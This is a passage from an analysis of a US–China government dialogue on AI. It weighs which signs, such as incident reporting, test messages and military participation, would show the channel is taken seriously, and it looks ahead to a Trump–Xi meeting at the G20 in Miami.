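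The two governments' later conduct could show which reading is right. The most telling sign would be a government reporting an embarrassing AI failure through the channel before the other side discovered it. Regular test messages, named contacts and a shared definition of an incident would show that both governments expect to use the channel. So would sending engineers and military officers to the dialogue as well as trade officials. The sceptics' case would be stronger if either country suspended the dialogue over Taiwan or the next chip rule, or used it mainly to complain about the other's companies. Moving from communication to restraint would require further steps, such as matching military orders on human control or a company delaying a model because of a warning from the other country.

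Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could start by writing down the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, with matching English and Chinese texts.
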